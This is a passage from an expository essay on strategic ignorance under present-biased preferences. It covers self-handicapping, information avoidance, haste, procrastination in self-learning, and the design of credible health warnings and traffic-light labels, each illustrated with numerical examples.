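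Suppose a student will certainly pass an exam if she studies and will pass with probability θ if she doesn't, so studying raises her chance by 1 − θ. With the novelist's payoffs and β = 0.4, Self 0 wants her to study if θ is below 0.9, but Self 1 studies only if θ is below 0.75. If she learned that θ was 0.8, she would stop studying, although Self 0 would want her to continue. Seeing a healthy balance presumably affects the saver in the same way.

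In both versions, people's beliefs about their ability must affect how hard they work. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, point out that in the novelist's version, greater confidence could also reduce effort. People who doubt their ability might work harder to make up for it, and confident people might become smug. People who stop once they reach a target would also do less if they thought themselves more able.

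To test this, the experimenters gave subjects a computer task with sliders that made it hard to track their own performance. The subjects then distributed 100 balls among 11 bins to show how likely they thought each level of productivity was. The experimenters told a randomly chosen group how productive they had been, and then everyone did the task again, stopping whenever they liked. Subjects who thought they were more productive worked more. Overconfident subjects who were told their productivity lowered their estimates and worked less than overconfident subjects who weren't told.

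Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch assigned the information at random, so their result is good evidence that bad news reduced effort in their task. It is not evidence that people avoid such news, because the subjects couldn't refuse it. The result also doesn't show whether the lost effort was worth making, which determines whether the information causes a loss or a gain in the model.

### Why confident people have more reason to refuse

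In the model, among people who would work without the information, those who are more confident in their ability are less willing to learn the truth about it.

Bénabou and Tirole call a person with density f over θ more confident than one with density g when the ratio f(θ)/g(θ) rises with θ. A higher average isn't enough. A woman who gives herself a 70% chance of being brilliant, with θ = 0.9, and a 30% chance of being hopeless, with θ = 0, has an average estimate of 0.63. The verdict is worth 0.3 to her, and she would accept it even with β = 0.4, because it might save her from writing a hopeless novel and can't put her in the disagreement range.

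They show that if one person would refuse free information to protect her motivation, so would anyone with the same β and project who is more confident in this sense. A more confident person thinks that if her θ is below the threshold at which an informed Self 1 would drop the project, it is probably not far below. The projects she would drop therefore look better to her on average, and she is more likely to regret dropping them.

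For example, suppose a more confident novelist's beliefs about θ have density 2θ, so she thinks high values more likely than low ones and her average estimate is 2/3. If Self 1's threshold is t, she expects the novels she would give up to have an average θ of 2t/3, whereas the original novelist expects t/2. She refuses the verdict for any β between 0.15 and 0.67, while the original novelist refuses it only between 0.2 and 0.5. If both have β = 0.6, the original novelist accepts the verdict because it is worth about 0.03 to her, and the confident one refuses it.

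The result doesn't mean that the harm from information keeps growing as confidence rises. All four women in the next table have β = 0.25, so each would write if she knew that θ was above 0.4.

| What she believes about θ | Average estimate | Writes without information? | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful: density 2(1 − θ) | 0.33 | no | 1.80 |
| Undecided: all values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.50 | yes | −0.40 |
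| Confident: density 2θ | 0.67 | yes | −0.27 |
| Secure: all values from 0.4 to 1 equally likely | 0.70 | yes | 0 |

The doubtful woman wants the verdict because nothing else will get her to write. The undecided and confident women both refuse it, but the confident one has less at stake because she is less likely to hear bad news. The secure woman doesn't care whether she hears it, since nothing her friend could tell her would change her mind. A woman who was sure that θ was below 0.4 wouldn't care either, because no verdict would get her to write.

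### Paying to stay ignorant

So far the woman could stay ignorant by declining an offer. Sometimes, though, a person will learn about her ability unless she acts to prevent it, and doing so may leave her worse off in other ways. Psychologists use the term self-handicapping for creating obstacles to one's own performance. *Why Do Students Use Strategies That Hurt Their Chances of Academic Success?* (Schwinger, Trautner and colleagues, 2021) describes how students may put off their work, hold back effort or take drugs before a test. The usual explanation is that they are protecting their self-image by making it possible to blame a failure on the obstacle. Bénabou and Tirole add the example of choosing a goal so ambitious that failure is almost certain, which also teaches a person little about what she could have achieved with an easier one.

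Their model offers a different motive. Suppose the novelist has to enter a short-story competition at date 0, and the judges' score will tell her exactly what θ is. If she writes her entry in an hour on the last night, the score will tell her nothing, but she will lose h units of utility because she gives up a chance of the prize. She self-handicaps if

βδ(L − G) ≥ h.

She multiplies the benefit by βδ because she pays the price immediately and gets the benefit later. With β = 0.4 and the original belief that all values of θ are equally likely, she will pay at most 0.4 × 0.0625 = 0.025.

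Stronger present bias (a lower β) raises this maximum by increasing the harm that the score would do, but also lowers it by making Self 0 care less about later harm. In the example the first effect is larger, because the maximum is 0.05 × (1/β − 2), which rises from zero at β = 0.5 to 0.025 at β = 0.4 and 0.1 at β = 0.25. If β is below 0.2, an uninformed Self 1 wouldn't write, and the woman would do her best in the competition in the hope of a high score.

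An exponential discounter with the same beliefs would never pay to make the score uninformative. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) contains a related result about someone deciding when to do a task. A sophisticated present-biased person may be willing to pay for a tax on her own payoff, even though the tax is the same whenever she does the task. Someone who believes, rightly or wrongly, that she is time-consistent would never pay for it. Paying to make one's own prospects worse can therefore reveal that a person expects self-control problems. Self-handicapping is weaker evidence of this than paying for the tax, since people may also handicap themselves to have an excuse.

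Confident people are more likely than undecided people to choose a handicap if it involves a very small loss, but the order may reverse if the loss is large. With β = 0.4, the undecided novelist will accept a loss of up to 0.025 to avoid knowing her score, and the confident one only up to about 0.017, so only the undecided one will choose a handicap with a loss of 0.02. With β = 0.6, the undecided novelist wants to know her score, while the confident one will accept a loss of up to about 0.002 to avoid it.

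Bénabou and Tirole suggest this ambiguity may explain why psychologists disagree about whether people with high or low self-esteem self-handicap more. They think the evidence leans slightly towards people with high self-esteem, and they note that handicaps in experiments often require little sacrifice. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute by measuring self-esteem, because either result could fit.

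Berglas and Jones (1978) reported the best-known experiments on self-handicapping in *Drug choice as a self-handicapping strategy in response to noncontingent success*. They gave college students either soluble or insoluble problems and told them they had done well. Before a retest, each student chose between a drug that supposedly improved performance and one that supposedly impaired it. Only men who had worked on the insoluble problems, and therefore had no idea how they had succeeded, preferred the impairing drug. A second experiment found the same preference among men but not among women.

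These men fit the description of someone whose confidence is high but fragile. Berglas and Jones presumed that the men wanted something other than themselves to blame for a probable failure, and their choice of drug doesn't show that they were trying to stay motivated for later work. They may also have cared what the experimenter thought of them. Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that people self-handicap more in public, where the excuse also works on others, and that their model covers only the private motive.

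*Parental educational anxiety and adolescents' academic self-handicapping* distinguishes behavioral handicaps that change performance, such as practicing less, from claimed ones, such as reporting illness before a test. If the novelist tells her friends that she was ill when she wrote a story, they may give a low score less weight. But if she knows that she was well, she learns just as much from the score, so a false claim can't do what the model requires. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 80 samples in which self-handicapping was associated with lower academic achievement. In the model, the chooser accepts a lower result now in order to get more effort later, and the correlation can't show whether that effort followed.

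Some recent experiments fit the model less well. Harvard Gazette's *Cracking the code of why, when some choose to self-handicap* (2025) reports that players were most likely to self-handicap when their competence was very high or very low. In the model, people who are confident that their ability is high or low have no reason to handicap themselves to avoid learning more about it. Competence is different from a person's uncertainty about it, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the model, but it suggests that many people self-handicap for other reasons.

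*Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2001) proposes a more direct test, which would measure present bias instead of self-esteem. It predicts that people who consider themselves more biased towards immediate gratification will be more willing to self-handicap or avoid information. This prediction would distinguish the theory from one in which people just enjoy thinking well of themselves. But it needs qualifying, because the more biased novelist (β = 0.15) wants to know her score and the less biased one (β = 0.4) does not. A fair test would also have to establish which people would attempt the later task without any news.

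## What happens when learning can continue or be put off?

The novelist had only one chance to learn, so turning down the friend's offer ruled out learning later. Most free information stays available, though, so a later self can look up what an earlier self chose not to learn. The consequences are easiest to follow with a harmful pleasure, where Self 0 fears that Self 1 will do too much rather than too little.

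Suppose a man expects his host to offer him a cigar after dinner tomorrow. Smoking it would give him pleasure worth 1 but harm his health later. The harm depends on his constitution and is 0 with probability 0.1, 1.8 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.4. He could learn how large it would be by taking a free test today. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

Self 1 weighs the full pleasure against half the harm, so he will smoke if the expected harm is below 2. Self 0 discounts both by the same factor and wants him to smoke only if the expected harm is below 1. Without the test, the expected harm is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.9, so Self 1 declines the cigar and Self 0 gets 0. The table shows what happens with the test. As before, Self 0's figures leave out the common factor β.

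| Harm | Probability | Value of smoking to Self 0 | Value of smoking to Self 1 | Informed Self 1 | Effect on Self 0's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | smokes | 0.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | smokes | −0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | −4 | −1.5 | declines | 0 |

The test changes Self 0's expected payoff by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so he should refuse it. A less detailed test might still be worth taking. An exponential discounter would smoke only if the harm were 0, and the test would be worth 0.1 to him.

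In this example, Self 0 has nothing to smoke today. If he did, he would also want the information for his own use, and he might like to smoke today and abstain from tomorrow on. Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *Information Nudges and Self-Control*, analyze a consumer in that position. At each of two dates he can enjoy a pleasure worth 1, which with probability θ causes harm C two dates later. In their numerical example, β = 1/2, δ = 1 and C = 3. If θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, the first self would most like to consume now and abstain next time. But his successor will consume at the same values of θ as he does, so they will either both consume or both abstain. If θ is above 1/2, he would rather that they both abstained. When he believes that θ is between 1/2 and 2/3, they both consume anyway, which Mariotti and colleagues call the harmful-consumption trap.

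Whether full information helps this consumer depends on what he would do without it. Suppose he thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1. The average is 0.6, so without information he consumes at both dates and expects −0.3. Learning θ would raise this to about 0.12. If the range is instead 0.4 to 1, the average is 0.7, which is just enough to make him abstain. He then expects 0 without information and about −0.04 if he learns θ. As with the novelist, information can hurt only if he would already behave as his first self wants without it.

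### A test that is available every day

In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) let both the temptation and the learning continue. A person decides repeatedly whether to consume a good that affects her future welfare. She doesn't know how large the effect is, but she can find out more by sampling, which is free. She can't commit her later selves to a level of consumption or to leaving the information alone. The second restriction makes her problem harder than the novelist's, because learning is permanent, while a later self can reverse her decision not to learn.

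Predicting what she will do requires an assumption about what her later selves take into account. In principle, each of them could respond to everything that has happened, but Carrillo and Mariotti look for a Markov perfect equilibrium. This is an intrapersonal equilibrium in which each self's action depends on the past only through a state variable describing the current situation. Here the state variable is the belief she has inherited, meaning the probability she attaches to each possible size of the harm. A strategy specifies, for every such belief, whether to sample and whether to consume. A self can't punish or reward her predecessors, since two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same behavior.

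Suppose the man in the cigar example can smoke every evening, with no last evening, and can take the test on any day. He learns nothing from smoking itself, because the harm comes too late. Let δ = 0.9 per day, and let the three harm figures be the harm as valued on the evening he smokes the cigar.

The test is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 to today's self for his own evening, because he would smoke if the harm turned out to be 0 or 1.8. But all his successors would know the result too, and their smoking would make each of their evenings worth −0.3 before discounting. The weights on future evenings add up to 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, so those evenings are together worth −1.35 to him today. Taking the test is therefore worth 0.15 − 1.35 = −1.2. If he expects his successors not to take the test either, refusing is worth 0, so he refuses.

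Tomorrow's self has the same belief and just as many evenings ahead of him. He too would gain 0.15 for himself and lose 1.35 through his successors, so he refuses, as does every later self. The learning never restarts, and this doesn't require any of them to feel bound by an earlier decision.

The man would view the test differently if he started from another belief. In the next table, the second column shows his expected payoff if he and his successors never take the test, and the fourth shows his expected payoff if he takes it today.

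| Probabilities of harm 0, 1.8 and 5 | Payoff if nobody takes the test | Behavior without the test | Payoff if he takes it today | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0 | never smokes | −1.2 | refuses |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0 | never smokes | −1.9 | refuses |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0 | never smokes | 1.5 | takes it |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | −3.3 | smokes every evening | −1.35 | takes it |

In the first two rows he refuses the test because he is already worried enough to abstain, and the truth would probably reassure him too much. In the third he takes it because there is a good chance that cigars are harmless to him. In the fourth he takes it because he would otherwise smoke every evening, and only learning that the harm is 5 could stop him.

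When each sample reveals only a little, someone can start out wanting to know more, sample for a while and then stop. The exact boundaries would differ from those in the table, because she would be choosing between one more sample and none, rather than between learning everything and learning nothing. But she would stop for the same reason as the man: her current belief makes her future selves behave as she wants, and more evidence might overturn it. Someone who refuses to learn more may therefore have already learned a good deal.

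People who stop in this way tend to make mistakes in one direction. Brocas and Carrillo (2000), in *The value of information when preferences are dynamically inconsistent*, note that strategic ignorance systematically biases people's beliefs about their payoffs. If ten men hold the belief in the first row and it is accurate for the group, all ten expect a harm of 2.9. For six of them the true figure is 1.8 or less, and they never find out. Men who think cigars are fairly safe, like the one in the fourth row, take the test and correct their mistakes. Most of the remaining errors therefore exaggerate the danger, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

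### When successors might look anyway

The man refuses the test because he expects his successors to refuse it too. If he expects tomorrow's self to take it, he can't prevent the loss of 1.35, because the smoking will start tomorrow whatever he does today. Taking the test now at least gains him 0.15 for this evening. Each self can reason this way, so there is a second equilibrium in which the first self takes the test at once and his expected payoff is −1.2 instead of 0.

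Carrillo and Mariotti prove that, whatever the current belief, every equilibrium with strategic ignorance gives all the selves a strictly higher expected payoff at the time of the decision than the one with complete learning. In the example, a single test reveals everything, so any self can bring about complete learning by taking it. A self who refuses must therefore expect at least as much from refusing. The one man in ten for whom cigars are harmless still loses a lifetime of pleasure that the test would have given him.

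The theorem ranks the equilibria but doesn't determine which one a person will end up in. The selves all prefer ignorance, but they may not settle on it, because today's self can't commit tomorrow's self to it. If today's self has some reason to think that tomorrow's self will take the test, his best reply is to take it today, even though both would have preferred that no self took it.

In this example, whether the man chooses strategic ignorance can depend on whether the temptation or the chance to learn has a definite end. Suppose he knows that he will give up dinners, and cigars with them, after a certain date. On the last evening he has no later selves to worry about, so he takes the test because it is worth 0.15 to him. The self before him foresees this and takes it too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier self, so the first self takes the test immediately. Now suppose instead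 that he can go on smoking indefinitely but the clinic will stop offering the test at the end of the month. On its last day he refuses, because refusing is now permanent and is worth 0, while taking the test is worth −1.2. Every earlier self can count on that refusal and also refuses, so he never takes the test.

### Rushing to get ahead of the news

In the cases so far, people learned only what they chose to learn. But news often arrives unasked. A person who can't refuse it may still be able to make it useless by taking an irreversible action before it comes.

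In *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, Brocas and Carrillo consider investments that bring a benefit now and a cost later, where the investor learns something between periods if she waits. A time-consistent investor never makes an investment with negative net present value, meaning one whose discounted costs exceed its discounted benefits, because she can always do nothing. Brocas and Carrillo show that a present-biased investor sometimes does, depending on how much news she expects.

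Suppose a woman with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 is thinking of buying a boat on credit. The boat would give her 10 units of utility immediately, and she expects the repayments, which start a month later, to reduce her utility by 21. Buying now is worth 10 − 0.5 × 21 = −0.5 to her. If she waits a month, Self 1 will buy the boat whenever she expects the loss from repayments to be below 20, but Self 0 wants her to buy it then only if the loss is below 10. The value of waiting therefore depends on what Self 1 will have learned.

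| News during the month | Possible burdens, equally likely | Buy now | Wait | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | −0.5 | 0 | waits and never buys |
| A little | 19 or 23 | −0.5 | −2.25 | buys now |
| A lot | 2 or 40 | −0.5 | 2 | waits, and buys if the burden is 2 |

With a little news, Self 1 has an even chance of learning that the burden is 19 and buying the boat. Seen from today, that purchase is worth 0.5 × (10 − 19) = −4.5, so waiting is worth −2.25. The woman knows the boat isn't worth having even now, but she buys it because she would rather make a slightly bad purchase and enjoy the immediate pleasure than leave Self 1 to make a worse one. If she could ignore the news, she would do that instead and get 0. With a lot of news, Self 1 buys only when Self 0 would agree, and waiting is valuable in the ordinary way. An exponential discounter would wait in all three cases,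 since buying now would be worth −11 to her.

The woman with the boat has only one later chance to buy. If she can put off the purchase indefinitely, her choice also depends on how far she trusts her later selves, as Brocas and Carrillo (1999) show in *On Rush and Procrastination*. In their model, each self learns the current cost of acting before she decides, and each period's cost is independent of the last. They find up to two stable equilibria, one patient and one hasty.

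For example, suppose the burden each month is 2 with probability 0.1 and 22 with probability 0.9, and let δ = 0.9. This month it is 22, so buying is worth 10 − 11 = −1. If the woman expects her later selves to wait for a burden of 2, waiting is worth about 1.9 and she waits. If she expects next month's self to buy whatever the burden, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × (10 − 20) = −4.5, and she buys now. Either expectation would prove correct. Before she knows the month's burden, the patient equilibrium is worth about 2.6 to her and the hasty one is worth 0. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that such a person could gain a lot from building a reputation with herself for patience, although they don't model how she would do so.

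Brocas and Carrillo apply the idea of haste to impulse buying. If sudden urges alone explained regretted purchases, the timing of payment shouldn't matter, whereas haste requires a delay between the pleasure and the payment. They say that impulse purchases are more frequent with credit cards, which is consistent with haste, but they present no data. An urge could also depend on when the bill is due. Miao's *Option Exercise with Temptation* (2004) derives investment at a loss from Gul and Pesendorfer's self-control preferences, under which an agent is tempted but time-consistent. A purchase that the buyer expects to regret is therefore weak evidence that she was trying to forestall a later self.

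Sometimes people can learn how much they like something only by trying it. The 2000 review by Brocas and Carrillo reports that they may then abstain completely from something that would do them good in moderation. For example, someone might enjoy an occasional evening at a casino and have little to fear from one visit. But she would learn from it how much she likes going, and her later selves might use that knowledge to go every week, so she stays away.

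### Bad news and broken resolutions

The smoker worries about reassuring news, but Kuehn and Wambach, in *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, look at people who avoid alarming news about their health. They observe that many people decline genetic tests even when the test is free and nobody else will see the result. In their model, people with time-inconsistent preferences develop strategies against their own inconsistency, and Kuehn and Wambach call these strategies will. Learning of a serious illness can cause this will to break down, in which case the information has negative value.

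This could happen, for example, to a woman who runs every week. Suppose that skipping a run gives her immediate relief worth 1 but harms her later health by 1.5. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, she gains 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 by skipping this week. Each later skip is worth 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25 to her today, because its relief and harm are both in the future. If she believes that skipping once would lead her to skip every later run, she will run this week as long as she expects to be fit for more than one further week. A healthy woman expects far more than that, so she keeps running.

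Now suppose there is a 10% chance that she has an illness which, in any week, leaves only a 40% chance that she can still run the week after. If she knew she had it, she would expect 0.4 + 0.16 + … ≈ 0.67 further weeks of running, too few to outweigh the temptation, so she would stop at once. If she doesn't know, she keeps running for as long as she can, which is what Self 0 wants. With a positive result, Self 0 would lose about 1.67 runs worth 0.5 each, or 0.83. A negative result would change nothing. Since the chance of a positive result is 10%, the test is worth about −0.08 to her.

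Her resolution depends on remembering whether she has already broken it, not only on her beliefs about the world, so it isn't a Markov strategy in the sense used above. It is also more fragile than the smoker's ignorance because she has to believe that one lapse will ruin the resolution, whereas the smoker only has to expect his future selves to think as he does.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the result may lead to treatment, which is the usual reason for medical tests. Even a modest chance of useful treatment would outweigh a loss of 0.08, so the argument applies best to diseases for which doctors can do little. People also have the most reason to dread hearing about those diseases. Kuehn and Wambach offer empirical evidence for their model, but a refusal to be tested is, on its own, consistent with either dread or present bias.

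### Meaning to find out later

People can also remain ignorant because they keep putting off learning something they do want to know. Christensen and Murooka (2019), in *Procrastination and Learning about Self-Control*, apply this idea to people's knowledge of their own present bias. They ask why people who repeatedly miss deadlines don't conclude that they are procrastinators.

In their model, an agent has a task to do but doesn't know whether her future selves will be time-consistent. She thinks there is a probability q that they will be. In any period she can learn the truth by thinking about her past behavior, which may take no effort but takes up the whole period. In the simplest version, she has to learn the truth before she can start the task. The task requires effort worth 1 and brings a benefit of just over 1.5 one period later.

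Suppose the agent is time-inconsistent and weights a payoff t periods away by 1/(1 + t/2). Doing the task next period is worth −2/3 + 1.5/2 = 1/12 to her now. Doing it in two periods is worth −1/2 + 1.5 × 2/5 = 1/10. So she prefers the later date, even though both dates are in the future.

- If she learns about herself now, she thinks there is a probability q that she will do the task next period, worth 1/12. Otherwise she will do it at some other time, worth 1/10 at most. The total is no more than q/12 + (1 − q)/10.
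- If she waits, she thinks there is a probability q that she will learn next period and do the task the period after. This is worth at least q/10.

Waiting is certain to look better if q/10 > q/12 + (1 − q)/10, which means q > 6/7. An agent this confident puts off learning, and next period she holds the same beliefs, so she puts it off again. If there is a deadline, she learns just in time to do the task in the last period. If there is none, she may never learn or do the task, although she would rather do it immediately than not at all.

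She can put off learning even when it has no downside, but only because her discounting is hyperbolic. The quasi-hyperbolic (β, δ) approximation usually gives the same predictions, but not here. It multiplies the value of the task by the same β whether she does it next period or the one after, so she prefers the earlier date and has no reason to delay learning. She may still delay if learning is slightly unpleasant, because the unpleasantness comes immediately. With β = 0.8, δ close to 1 and q = 0.95, an unpleasantness of 0.09 is enough to make her put off a task worth 0.4 to her.

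Christensen and Murooka also give the example of a young woman choosing between university and an apprenticeship. If she knew she was time-consistent, she would start university now, and if she knew she wasn't, she would start the apprenticeship. Because she thinks she is probably time-consistent, she plans to go to university next year. A year later she makes the same plan, and she ends up with neither qualification.

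The result depends on two strong assumptions: learning takes time that the agent could otherwise spend on the task, and she learns nothing from her behavior unless she decides to. Someone who has postponed the same task thirty times has plenty of evidence about herself, but in the model she ignores it until she chooses to think about it. Christensen and Murooka contrast their result with one by Ali (2011), in which time-inconsistent people who update their beliefs automatically and have access to flexible commitment devices eventually learn everything about their self-control. Whether automatic or deliberate learning is more realistic depends on people's habits of reflection, which the theory can't establish.

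### Who refuses, and who only postpones

The smoker foresees what his future selves would do with the test result, and the self who chooses ignorance judges that he gains from it. The procrastinator fully intends to learn about her self-control, but she is wrong about what her future selves will do. She never learns, and she is worse off as a result.

Like the naive novelist, a completely naive smoker would have no strategic reason to refuse the information. In the one-evening example, he expects Self 1 to smoke only if the harm is 0, so he takes the test and ends up with −0.3 on average. A smoker who foresaw some bias but expected his β to exceed 1/1.8, or about 0.56, would do the same.

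But a naive man may stay ignorant by accident. Suppose the man who can smoke every evening is naive, and visiting the clinic is a nuisance that lowers his payoff by 0.5. He thinks the result would bring him 0.15 this evening and 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 over all later evenings, so going today is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to him. If he goes tomorrow, he loses this evening's 0.15 but the nuisance counts as only 0.225, so going tomorrow is worth 0.45 − 0.225 = 0.225. He decides to go tomorrow, and makes the same decision every day, so he never goes. Since he never smokes while he is uninformed, his procrastination happens to protect him from the test, and he gets 0, the same as the sophisticated man who refuses it on purpose.

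An observer who saw only that both men had missed the test couldn't tell them apart. If a nurse removed the nuisance by coming to the door, the naive man would take the test that day and the sophisticated man would send her away. They would also act differently if they were told that today was the last chance. The naive man would go to the clinic, because 0.1 is better than nothing, and the sophisticated man would stay at home, more confident than before that none of his later selves would find out.

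## How much should the present self let its successors know?

The sophisticated smoker sends the nurse away because her test would reveal the exact harm. He would welcome a test with fewer possible results. In the version with a single cigar tomorrow evening, the harm is 0, 1.8 or 5, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Self 1 smokes if the expected harm is below 2.

A doctor who knows the harm from smoking might agree to say only whether it is zero. If it is, Self 1 smokes, and Self 0 is glad. If it isn't, Self 1 expects a harm of (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9, or about 3.2, and doesn't smoke.

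| What the doctor reveals | Chance that Self 1 smokes | Self 0's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the harm is zero | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whether the harm is 5 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| The exact figure | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The second and third rows both involve a yes-or-no answer, but only the one in the second row helps. A man whose harm is 1.8 would smoke if he knew it. If he is told only "not zero", he is grouped with the men whose harm is 5, and the group's average is high enough to stop him. If he is told only "not 5", he is grouped with the men whose harm is zero, so he would still smoke. An exponential discounter would get 0.1 from either the yes-or-no answer or the exact figure, so he has no reason to ask the doctor to withhold anything.

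The arrangement's weakness is that Self 1 would like to know the exact harm. After "not zero", there is a 5/9 chance that the harm is 1.8 and that smoking is worth 0.1 to him, so the exact figure is worth about 0.06. If he can smoke on only one evening, Self 0 needs a doctor who will refuse to say more. A man who can smoke every evening may not need one. Asking for the exact figure would gain him the same 0.06 tonight but lose him about 2 through his successors' smoking, so he doesn't ask as long as he expects them not to ask either. The yes-or-no answer is worth 0.55 to him, and the full test is worth −1.2.

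### Where to draw the line

"Not zero" works because enough of the men who hear it face a harm of 5. If nearly all of them faced 1.8, they would infer that their own harm was probably small and would smoke anyway. Mariotti and colleagues ask what rule for giving warnings is best when a warning has to be believable in this sense. Their consumer has two chances to enjoy a pleasure that causes harm C with probability θ each time. Somebody who knows θ, such as a doctor, commits in advance to a rule about what to say, and the consumer knows the rule. The doctor wants what the first self wants, and can be vague but can't lie.

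Two levels of risk matter. The consumer abstains at both dates if he believes that θ is above

a = 1/(βδ²C),

and otherwise consumes at both. The first self would rather abstain twice than consume twice if θ is above

h = a(1 + βδ)/(1 + δ),

which is lower than a whenever β is below 1. With β = 1/2, δ = 1 and C = 3, these come to 2/3 and 1/2.

Mariotti and colleagues show that the doctor can do at least as well with a cutoff as with any other rule, warning everyone whose risk is above it and no one below. Suppose another rule leaves 40% of patients without a warning. If the doctor instead leaves out the 40% with the lowest risks, the same number of people consume, but they come to less harm. Those who are warned have a higher average risk than before, so they have more reason to take the warning seriously.

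The doctor would like to warn everyone whose risk is above h. Those warned will abstain if their average risk is at least a. For example, if h is 0.5, a is 2/3, and all risks from 0.4 to 1 are equally likely, the people warned have an average risk of 0.75, so they abstain. This rule is worth 0.025 to the first self, compared with 0 for silence and about −0.04 for the exact figure. When the range is 0.2 to 1, the rule is worth about 0.17, compared with −0.3 for silence and 0.12 for the exact figure.

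If the people above h have an average risk below a, they will ignore the warning. The doctor must then raise the cutoff until the average risk above it is exactly a. People whose risk lies between h and the new cutoff get no warning and go on consuming, although their first selves would prefer to abstain. Warning them too would bring the average risk below a, and everyone would ignore the warning. Mariotti and colleagues suggest alcohol warnings for pregnant women as an example, since many other people would also do better to drink less.

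The next table shows how the cutoff depends on β when all risks from 0 to 1 are equally likely, with δ and C as before. Harmful consumption means that people consume even though their first selves would rather abstain at both dates.

| β | First self wants to abstain above | Informed consumer abstains above | Best cutoff for a warning | Harmful consumption with the best warning | Harmful consumption with exact figures |
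|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 26% | 31% |

With β = 0.4, people whose risk is above 0.58 have an average risk of 0.79, which is too low to make them abstain. The doctor has to start the warning at 0.67, where the average reaches 0.83. The first self still expects 0.40 from this rule, compared with 0.33 from exact figures and 0.20 from silence. If everyone obeyed, he could expect at most 0.41.

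As the bias gets stronger, the doctor can warn fewer people, and more people consume. Harmful consumption need not increase, because a more biased first self also wants more pleasure for himself, which raises h. In the table, harmful consumption begins when β falls below 3/7 and grows as β falls further. But Mariotti and colleagues show that for some distributions with very few people at the highest risks, slightly weakening an already severe bias can increase harmful consumption. If instead risks rise across the population, fewer people consume under the best rule, both because abstaining is better for more of them and because a warning is easier to believe.

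People below the cutoff will consume whether the doctor gives them exact figures or just tells them that they are below it.

### One label for everybody

A food label has to serve every shopper. Suppose some shoppers have β = 0.7 and others β = 0.4. In the table, the best warning for the first group starts at a risk of 0.40 and the best warning for the second at 0.67. A label with three colors can give each group its own best rule: green below 0.40, yellow from 0.40 to 0.67, and red above that. A yellow product has an average risk of 0.54, which is enough to stop the first group but not the second. A red product has an average risk of 0.83, which is enough to stop both.

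This works only if the groups differ enough. If the more patient shoppers had β = 0.58, their own warning would start at 0.45, and yellow products would average 0.56. That is below the 0.57 these shoppers need, so they would ignore yellow. The designer would have to raise the border between green and yellow to 0.48, raise the one between yellow and red to 0.70, or raise both by smaller amounts. Raising the first hurts the more patient shoppers and raising the second hurts the less patient ones, so the best compromise depends on the size of each group.

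If the groups are even more alike, the best label may use yellow for both the middling products and the very worst. Including the worst products makes yellow alarming enough to stop the more patient shoppers. Mariotti and colleagues admit that such a label loses much of its intuitive appeal, and a regulator seems unlikely to adopt it. When shoppers' β can take any value in a range, Mariotti and colleagues find, under some further assumptions, that the best label gives the exact risk up to a threshold and a single red warning above it.

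The designer needs to know how biased people are and how risk varies among them, and shoppers need to know the rule and draw the right conclusions from it. Mariotti and colleagues mention a study in which adolescents dismissed graphic cigarette warnings as showing the worst case. That fits the idea that a warning aimed at everybody is hard to believe, though it doesn't show that a narrower one would have worked better. The same researchers say the evidence is mixed on whether traffic-light labels make information more effective.

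### When the adviser wants something else

A tobacco lobbyist could use the same method to get more people to smoke. In the cigar example, nobody smokes if they are told nothing. Suppose the lobbyist sponsors a test that reports "lower risk" for every man whose harm is 0 or 1.8 and for a random quarter of the men whose harm is 5. It reports "high risk" for the rest. A man who hears "lower risk" then expects a harm of (0.5 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 5)/0.7 = 2, which is just low enough for him to smoke. So 70% of the men smoke, compared with the 60% who would if they knew their exact harm, and Self 0's expected payoff is −0.7.

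Every statement in the lobbyist's test is true of the group that hears it, and 30% of the men receive a warning and heed it. Mariotti and colleagues point out that a policymaker who overlooked people's self-control problems might mistake such a scheme for a public health measure. If people would consume without the test, the lobbyist does best to tell them nothing.

A health authority that cares only about reducing consumption can make the opposite mistake and warn too many people. With β = 0.5 in the table, it would warn everyone whose risk is above 1/3, because that is the largest group that would still obey. Some of these people would then abstain even though the first self would want them to consume. With β = 0.4, the authority and the first self want the same cutoff, since neither can make a wider warning believable.

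### Staying away from one subject

A person can often choose what to learn about as well as how much to learn. In *Strategic Attribute Learning*, Benkert, Matysková and Starkov (2025) study a researcher who divides a limited number of tests among several unknown attributes. Someone else then uses the results to choose a number. Both want the number to be close to a weighted sum of the attributes, but they use different weights. The researcher never tests an attribute if the other person gives it no weight, or at least twice the weight the researcher gives it.

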